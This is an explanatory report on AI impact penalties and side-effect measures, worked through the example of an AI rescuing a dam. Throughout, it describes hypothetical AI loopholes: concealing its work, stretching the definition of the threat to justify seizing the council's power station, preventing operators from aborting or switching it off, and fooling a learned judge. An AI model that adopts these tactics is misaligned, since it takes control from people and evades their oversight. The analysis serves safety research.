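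Some work on low impact favours AIs that nobody notices. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is on. This is meant to ensure that the AI affects the world only through its decisions, and not through the fact that it exists. One of their measures defines impact by how easy it is to detect. For example, if nobody today could tell whether a person had lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact.

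This idea can be applied to an AI by imagining an ideal observer who receives random pieces of evidence about the world perhaps 50 years later. The observer stops once the evidence favours either the AI having been on or its having been off by about ten to one. The less evidence the observer needs, the larger the AI's impact. Under a measure like this, hiding a rescue is no longer a loophole, because the AI is doing what its designers rewarded. The measure still offers some protection, since a cover-up can also leave traces that the observer may find.

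Arbital takes nearly the opposite view of what should count. It argues that even if people wanted an AI to conceal its own existence, they would hardly want the results of its work to go unnoticed, or want it to count as a side effect when someone notices them.

The designers could redraw the graph so that the threat variable records whether the AI has visibly saved the dam. The residents would then be equally grateful in both worlds, so their gift would add nothing to the penalty, and the AI would lose its reason for secrecy. But the AI could then acquire whatever people give it out of gratitude without being penalized, and an AI with more dams to protect would have a strong reason to make people as grateful as possible.

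Neither graph gives a good answer, so the problem is the formula. It measures how much the council's control has changed, but doesn't account for why the residents changed it or whether they would have agreed if they had known what the AI wanted the station for.

### Stretching what counts as safe

The remaining way for unrelated effects to become exempt is through the wording that defines the threat. The designers said the AI should neutralise "the threat to the dam", and an AI with an open-ended duty gains if that phrase covers more things.

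Suppose the AI points out that a dam isn't really safe just because it is standing. A council employee could open the wrong gate, or a saboteur could break into the control room. On this view, the threat is over only when nobody else can operate the station. The AI could then add that a hostile newspaper might persuade the residents to stop its repairs. Let the newspaper's closure add 3 points to the penalty. The threat-removed penalties are:

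| The threat is over when | Penalty for taking the station | Penalty for closing the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| The dam holds | 5 | 3 |
| Nobody else can make the dam fail | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody can obstruct the AI's work on the dam | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the threat is gone from the comparison world, which by this definition means the council can no longer operate the station there. The AI's seizure therefore makes no difference. In the third row, the comparison world has no hostile newspaper either.

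Changing the formula doesn't help, because the fault is in the definition, which now includes the harm. The matched penalty is also 0 wherever the table has a 0, since it puts both worlds in the condition that the AI's plan produces. The threat-in-place penalty is 0 throughout, because the flood destroys the station and the newspaper in both worlds.

The same change can affect the task score. If the AI earns T only when the threat is over, then under the second definition it earns nothing for just repairing the dam, because the council could still make the dam fail. To earn T, it has to seize the station, which is a side effect the designers wanted to prevent.

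Each step towards the wider definition is easy to defend. Engineers worry about human error and sabotage, so a definition that ignored them would seem careless. The threat is still the failure of the dam, so the AI doesn't need to get a new threat added to the list. It only needs some influence over how low the risk must be before the dam counts as safe. The council can keep its station if a 1% chance of sabotage is acceptable, but probably not if the limit is one in a million.

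The AI may well have that influence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty using its own estimates of what is likely. They worry that a sloppy definition might let the AI change the penalty by changing how it processes its inputs. The designers could add a clause for each stretched reading of "threat" they foresee, such as a rule that newspapers never count as a threat to a dam. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that repeated patching stops when people run out of objections to an idea, which can happen before the idea is safe.

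A designer might prefer to leave no room for interpretation, and define the threat by an instrument such as a gauge in the dam wall. The threat is over when the gauge reads "safe". This makes the definition too narrow, and the original problem returns. The gauge responds to the dam's condition, but the households and the station depend on the dam itself:

```
A ────→ D ────→ gauge
        │
        └─────→ H, C
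```

Setting the gauge to "safe" in both worlds doesn't affect the dam, which still holds in the world where the AI repairs it and fails in the world where the AI is idle. All three formulas therefore give 15 points for a plain repair and 10 for a repair with a seizure, as the plain penalty did.

Armstrong and Levinstein could use an announcement as a sign of success because they conditioned on it, but these formulas set the gauge by intervention.

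## Ways to narrow the exemption

Some of the loopholes depend on where designers draw a variable in the causal graph. Designers could close these loopholes by comparing the AI's rescue with other rescues instead of tracing routes through the graph.

### Exempting what most rescues have in common

Arbital tentatively suggests this approach for its example of painting cars pink. The owner's surprise is an ordinary consequence of the task, because most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, but machines that keep replicating afterward are not, because few ways of painting a car leave them behind.

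Arbital gives no formula, so the one below is this report's own. Let r₁ to rₙ be a reference set, meaning a list of n ways to save the dam. The penalty is the average difference between the AI's valley and the valleys that those rescues would produce:

R(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ d(V(a), V(rᵢ))

Suppose the list has ten rescues. All ten keep the thousand households in the valley, and nine leave the council in control of the power station.

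| Plan | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Repair the dam | 0.5 |
| Repair the dam and seize the station | 4.5 |
| Repair the dam with gates that only the AI can operate | 4.5 |
| Do nothing | 14.5 |

The plain repair differs from one in ten of the reference rescues, while the seizure differs from nine in ten. The AI-only gates get the same score as the seizure however the designers draw the graph, because the formula only compares how the valleys end up and never sets a threat variable. Software that waits for the dam to hold before taking the station also totals 4.5, because the formula uses the AI's actual valley, where the dam holds.

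The reference set can also remove the AI's reason to hide a rescue. Suppose the residents know about the repair in nine of the ten reference valleys, and a difference in what they know is worth 6 points. A secret rescue then has a penalty of 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9. If the rescue is open and the residents then give the AI the station, the penalty is 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1, so the AI does better by being open.

The penalty for drastic but necessary measures also falls. Suppose the crews close the valley's road in nine of the ten reference rescues, which reduces trade by 8 points, and close a single lane in the tenth, which reduces it by 2. Closing the road then adds only 0.6 points to the AI's penalty, whereas it would add 8 under the threat-removed penalty. If nearly every way of stopping a hostile AI involved melting the world's GPUs, melting them would add very little to the penalty.

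But the AI now loses 14.5 points for doing nothing. Raising the penalty weight μ gives it more reason to act, so doing nothing is no longer a safe default. Even without the task score, a rescue that caused 14 points of damage elsewhere would score as well as no rescue. Designers could use the reference set only for plans that save the dam and compare other plans with doing nothing. But then an AI that had already seized the station and couldn't return it would prefer the flood if μ were above T/4.5, as it might be under the matched penalty.

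### Which rescues count as typical

The result depends on how the designers count "ways" of saving the dam. Suppose they add 80 more rescues to the list, all using AI-only gates and differing only in the make of the lock. The council now keeps its station in 9 of 90 reference valleys. The penalty is now 4.5 points for the plain repair and 0.5 for the seizure, although nothing in the real valley has changed. Arbital raises as open questions what measure over ways of doing a task would make "most" precise, and whether that measure would have its own problems.

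Designers could weight each rescue by how likely ordinary engineers would be to choose it. In the comments under Vika's post on baselines, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner similarly suggests training a "dumber" policy and using its behaviour as the baseline. This would help represent what normally happens, which the AI would improve on. In the valley, a weaker system that had repaired many ordinary dams could supply the reference rescues. This approach would be less useful for a threat that only a much more capable AI could stop, because the weaker system might never produce a successful rescue.

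Typical rescues can also be harmful. If an army usually saves dams by taking over the valley and keeping the power station, the formula favours an AI that does the same.

Arbital's objection about the nuclear plant also applies here. People would want an AI to shut the plant down more safely than is typical. In the road example, an AI that finds a way to close only one lane loses 5.4 points for being unlike the other rescuers, while an AI that closes the whole road loses 0.6.

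Designers could try to fix this by penalising only effects larger than those of a typical rescue. The AI would then neither lose nor gain points for closing a single lane. However, whether one effect is larger than another depends on the baseline. If the plant was safe to begin with, a release of radioactivity is clearly a larger change than no release. But if the baseline is a flooded valley, saving the dam and seizing the station is a smaller change than saving the dam and leaving the station alone. The designers would have to make value judgements about which direction is better for each outcome.

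The reference set also leaves some loopholes. Every rescue on the list has to count as neutralising the threat, so if an AI persuades the designers that the threat is over only when nobody else can operate the station, the council loses the station in all ten reference valleys. The AI is then penalised 5 points for the plain repair and nothing for the seizure. If the AI has installed a program that seizes the station whenever the AI is idle, the program will also run in any reference rescue that someone else carries out. To prevent this, the designers would have to start those rescues from the valley as it was before the AI touched it.

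Chaotic systems such as the weather also cause difficulty. Any two rescues disturb the air differently, so the weather a year later will differ too. If the formula compares the exact weather after each rescue, every plan gets a large penalty for changing it, and an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane may be penalized no more than one that only repairs a dam. Arbital warns of this problem for impact measures generally. Comparing the probability of a hurricane after each rescue would help, but requires a good model of the weather.

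### Removing the reward for what the AI gains

An AI with twenty more dams to protect had a reason to take the power station, since the electricity would help it save them. Designers could keep an exempt penalty and also remove that reason, by using a path-specific objective for the AI's later work. The combination, which is this report's own, gives the AI the score

T·D(a) + B(a, Z(ā)) − μ·R(a)

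T·D(a) is the full reward for saving this dam. B is the AI's reward from the later dams, and Z stands for the resources the AI might gain from the rescued valley, such as the station's electricity. The designers calculate B as if Z had the value it would have had by default, so taking the station doesn't increase B.

Without this change, the station is worth 1.8T to the AI. The reference-set penalty for taking it is 4 points higher than for the plain repair, so the penalty deters the seizure only if μ is above 0.45T. With the change, the station is worth nothing in the AI's score, so any positive μ deters the seizure.

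The change also makes mistakes in the exemption less dangerous. If the designers accidentally exempt the AI-only gates, the AI no longer has a reason to prefer them for their electricity. It may still install them because they take a day less, so the valley has to withstand accidental harm, as it would under Farquhar and colleagues' original method.

This works best if the AI's job ends with one dam. An AI responsible for future threats should prepare for them, and some of its preparations will use what it gains from earlier rescues. Suppose a workshop in the valley can make spare gates, which would raise the AI's chance of saving each later dam from 90% to 95%. Over 20 later dams, the gates are worth 20 × 0.05T = T. The AI has no reason to order the gates if the designers include them in Z, but leaving them out also gives it a reason to take over the workshop.

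The designers would therefore have to separate acceptable preparations from unacceptable ones and watch for substitutes. If Z covers electricity but not money, the AI can take the station, sell the electricity and buy gates with the proceeds. Including every useful resource in Z would prevent such substitutions, but the AI would then plan for the next twenty dams as if nothing it acquired could help.

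### Permitted consequences and questions for the operators

Arbital suggests that, in normal operation, people may need to permit only a few further consequences. An AI that cures cancer might be permitted to let people notice that they feel healthier and to let a larger population use more resources. It can then minimise its other effects. For the dam, the permitted consequences might be that residents stay, house prices rise and people talk about the repair.

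If the AI's best plan has other large effects, it can ask a person about them. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of an agent's surroundings into three groups. The agent may change "free" features, must never change "locked" ones, and doesn't know whether it may change the rest. It treats every unknown feature as locked until a person says otherwise.

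In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes that might contain something fragile, or opening a door. The robot chooses its questions in two steps:

1. It works out which unknown features could affect its best plan under some set of answers. No best plan would ever move one of the boxes, so it doesn't ask about that box.
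2. If it may ask about only a few features, it considers how much worse each possible question could turn out to be than the best alternative. It asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found the question with the smallest worst-case loss. Its advantage over the best known shortcut was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers an agent that starts with no safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

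In the valley, such an AI would treat council control as locked until it had asked. Zhang and colleagues also describe "revertible" features, which an agent may change if it restores them by the end. A robot might be allowed to open a door, for example, as long as it closes it again. Similarly, if a repair needed the station's electricity, the council could let the AI run the station during the work on condition that it handed the station back.

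The rule compares every locked feature with its initial value, regardless of what changed it. This helps with the flood, because the council starts with its station, so losing it to the water would break the rule. But if the residents later voted to close the station, the AI would have to stop them or ask for permission. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the ways a feature can change. If the council declares control of the station free to change, the AI may take control for any reason.

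The choice of baseline also matters if the AI shows the operators its effects in order of size, as Arbital suggests. If the AI compares its effects with a flooded valley, a plan to repair the dam and seize the station will show a thousand extra households and no change in council control, so the operators wouldn't learn about the seizure. The list has to compare the plan with a sound dam or with other rescues. It also has to group related effects, or the AI could split one seizure into fifty changes, each too small to mention.

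### A rescue that can stop halfway

Operators may discover a problem only after the work has started. Arbital describes abortable plans, which the AI designs so that people can stop them at any point. The steps already taken and the steps needed to stop should together have as little impact as possible. If an AI paints a car with replicating nanomachines, for example, every machine should contain a quiet self-destruct mechanism.

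For the dam, "as little impact as possible" again raises the problem of the flooded baseline. If impact is measured against the AI doing nothing, the lowest-impact way to stop a half-finished repair may be to remove the new supports and let the valley flood. The designers need an abort that ends the AI's other activities but leaves the supports standing. For instance, a manual override could return control of the gates to the council, and any software the AI had installed could delete itself.

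The operators would need to approve irreversible steps in advance, such as draining the reservoir just before the growing season. The AI also loses T if someone aborts a repair that would have succeeded, so it has a reason to keep the operators from aborting unless the designers remove that reason separately.

### Simpler exemptions in recent training methods

Recent training methods exempt or penalise things that are easier to specify than causal routes. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train agents to change one chosen part of their surroundings and leave the rest alone. They describe the environment by a list of variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up a tool. Each skill the agent learns has one or more target variables. The training reward is

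(reward for controlling the target variables) − (penalty for changing the others)

The penalty compares the other variables with their values when the skill began. The penalty for changing one variable could be up to 10 points in two of the three adapted algorithms, and up to 2 in the third.

The method was tested in small grid worlds. With the same number of skills in sequence, agents trained this way covered between 2.7 and 5.3 times as much of the environment as agents without targets. In one world, the agent had to gather resources without trampling plants. An agent with focused skills avoided the plants even when its task reward ignored them, while agents using other methods earned the reward but trampled the plants.

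An earlier method discouraged side effects by making them carry no information about which skill the agent was using. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this allows a robot arm to knock over a cup of coffee, as long as every skill does so. The reference-set penalty similarly fails to count harm that every rescue causes.

If the dam is the target variable, the penalty works well in the basic case. The valley starts with a thousand households and a council-run station, so a plain repair gets no penalty and a seizure gets a penalty of 5. AI-only gates also get a penalty of 5, even if they count as part of the dam, because the method exempts only the target itself, not everything that follows from it.

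For the same reason, it can penalise the benefits of a rescue. If the residents had left before the AI began work, their return would add 10 points to the penalty. The method also misses effects that arrive after a skill ends, and the skills in the experiments lasted at most 40 steps. Software that takes the station months later would incur no penalty. Turner also warns that if the baseline uses the current state and the penalty counts the options an agent loses, switching the agent off looks like a very large change, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

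*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises particular actions. The "path" in its advice to "penalize the path" is the sequence of actions an agent takes, not a route in a causal graph. The agent earns a reward for completing its task. A program also checks each action against fixed rules, subtracting points for a violation and adding points for a required step, such as checking a condition before acting.

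Li and Shi trained a small language model to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The model broke the rules 0.66 times per task on average, compared with 3.71 times for a model trained only on results. It also took about 13 productive actions per task instead of about 4, so the drop in violations didn't come from doing less. Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect a highly capable agent.

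When the researchers trained models on the penalty alone, every run ended with no completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. An AI guarding a dam would also do nothing if its penalty were too large compared with T.

A rule against operating the station without the council's consent would catch an open seizure without anyone having to imagine a valley with a sound dam. But people must write such rules by hand, and each rule covers only the conduct it names. This one would miss an AI that bought the council's debts, accepted the station as a gift or installed gates that only it could operate. Li and Shi advise against replacing the rules with a learned judge of good conduct, because the agent could learn to fool the judge.

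### Can designers avoid judging what is valuable?

Each of these repairs requires someone to choose reference rescues, resources, variables or rules. Researchers disagree about how much those choices have to reflect human values.

The Arbital article expresses hope that low impact has a simple core, even if "bad impact" doesn't. Someone might find a definition that survives several years of attempts to break it, or an AI might learn the concept from examples without anyone writing it down. The article lists cases that such a concept would have to sort correctly. For instance, the hospital income lost to a cancer cure should count as a small extra impact, while a radioactive release should count as a large one. The article says that sorting these cases without relying on values seems difficult but might be possible.

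In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna says that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. She mentions Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it may matter a lot if the owner needed that particular water. The physical change is much the same in both cases, so the measure needs to include some information about the owner's preferences.

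The interviewer, Daniel Filan, offers a harder case for anyone who wants to avoid relying on values. A butterfly may change the whole world's weather a year later, and an AI may deliberately send a hurricane towards a city, but only the hurricane should count. One answer is to count only the effects that the AI can foresee. A concern raised on Arbital is that this might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

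Krakovna doesn't think an impact measure needs to be free of values. Designers can put preferences into how they describe the world, or give some outcomes more weight than others. Krakovna is unsure whether such a measure would still have an advantage over teaching an AI what people want, but suggests that a separate impact penalty might make the AI's goals easier for people to inspect.

Commenters on Krakovna's post disagree in more detail about "semantic structure", which roughly means information about what things are and why they matter. Armstrong argues that a penalty needs it to distinguish killing a pedestrian from startling a pigeon. Krakovna replies that a measure based on lost options can already distinguish them, because killing the pedestrian removes many more options. Koen Holtman, who has also worked on such measures, asks whether counting options could reproduce people's views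 about driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna agrees that designers probably need some semantic structure, but thinks an AI could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Turner separates two purposes an impact measure might serve: stopping an AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and preventing ordinary damage such as broken vases. Turner expects that a clean solution to the first problem, if one exists, won't need semantic structure, but that a full solution to the second will.

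For the dam, this suggests that designers could rely less on values when judging whether a rescue gives the AI control than when judging a drained reservoir or a closed road. A measure of the AI's own power might detect the seizure, the AI-only gates and the residents' gift without a list of everything the council cares about. Holtman doubts that looking at the AI alone is enough, because the danger arises when two or more parties with different goals compete for power. If the AI saves the dam and hands the station to a private company, the AI's power may not grow, but the council still loses the station.
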